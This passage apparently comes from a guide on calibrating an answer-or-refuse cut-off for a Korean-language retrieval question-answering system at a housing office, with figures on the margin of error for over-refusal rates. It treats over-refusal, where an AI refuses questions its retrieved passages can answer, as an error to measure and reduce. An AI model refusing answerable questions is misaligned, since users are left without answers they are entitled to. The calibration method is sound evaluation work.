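To calibrate a real system, a housing office could collect Korean questions with the passages its search returns, and have people label which questions those passages can answer. It could then use half of the questions to choose the cut-off and the other half to check the error rates. If the over-refusal rate is 16%, the margin of error is about ±7 percentage points with 100 answerable questions in the second half, and less than ±4 points with 400.

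The questions should come from the office's own users and documents, because the same model can refuse far more readily on one Korean test than on another. English questions about Korean documents may need their own cut-off. Changing the model, prompt or retriever is a reason to recheck the cut-offs.
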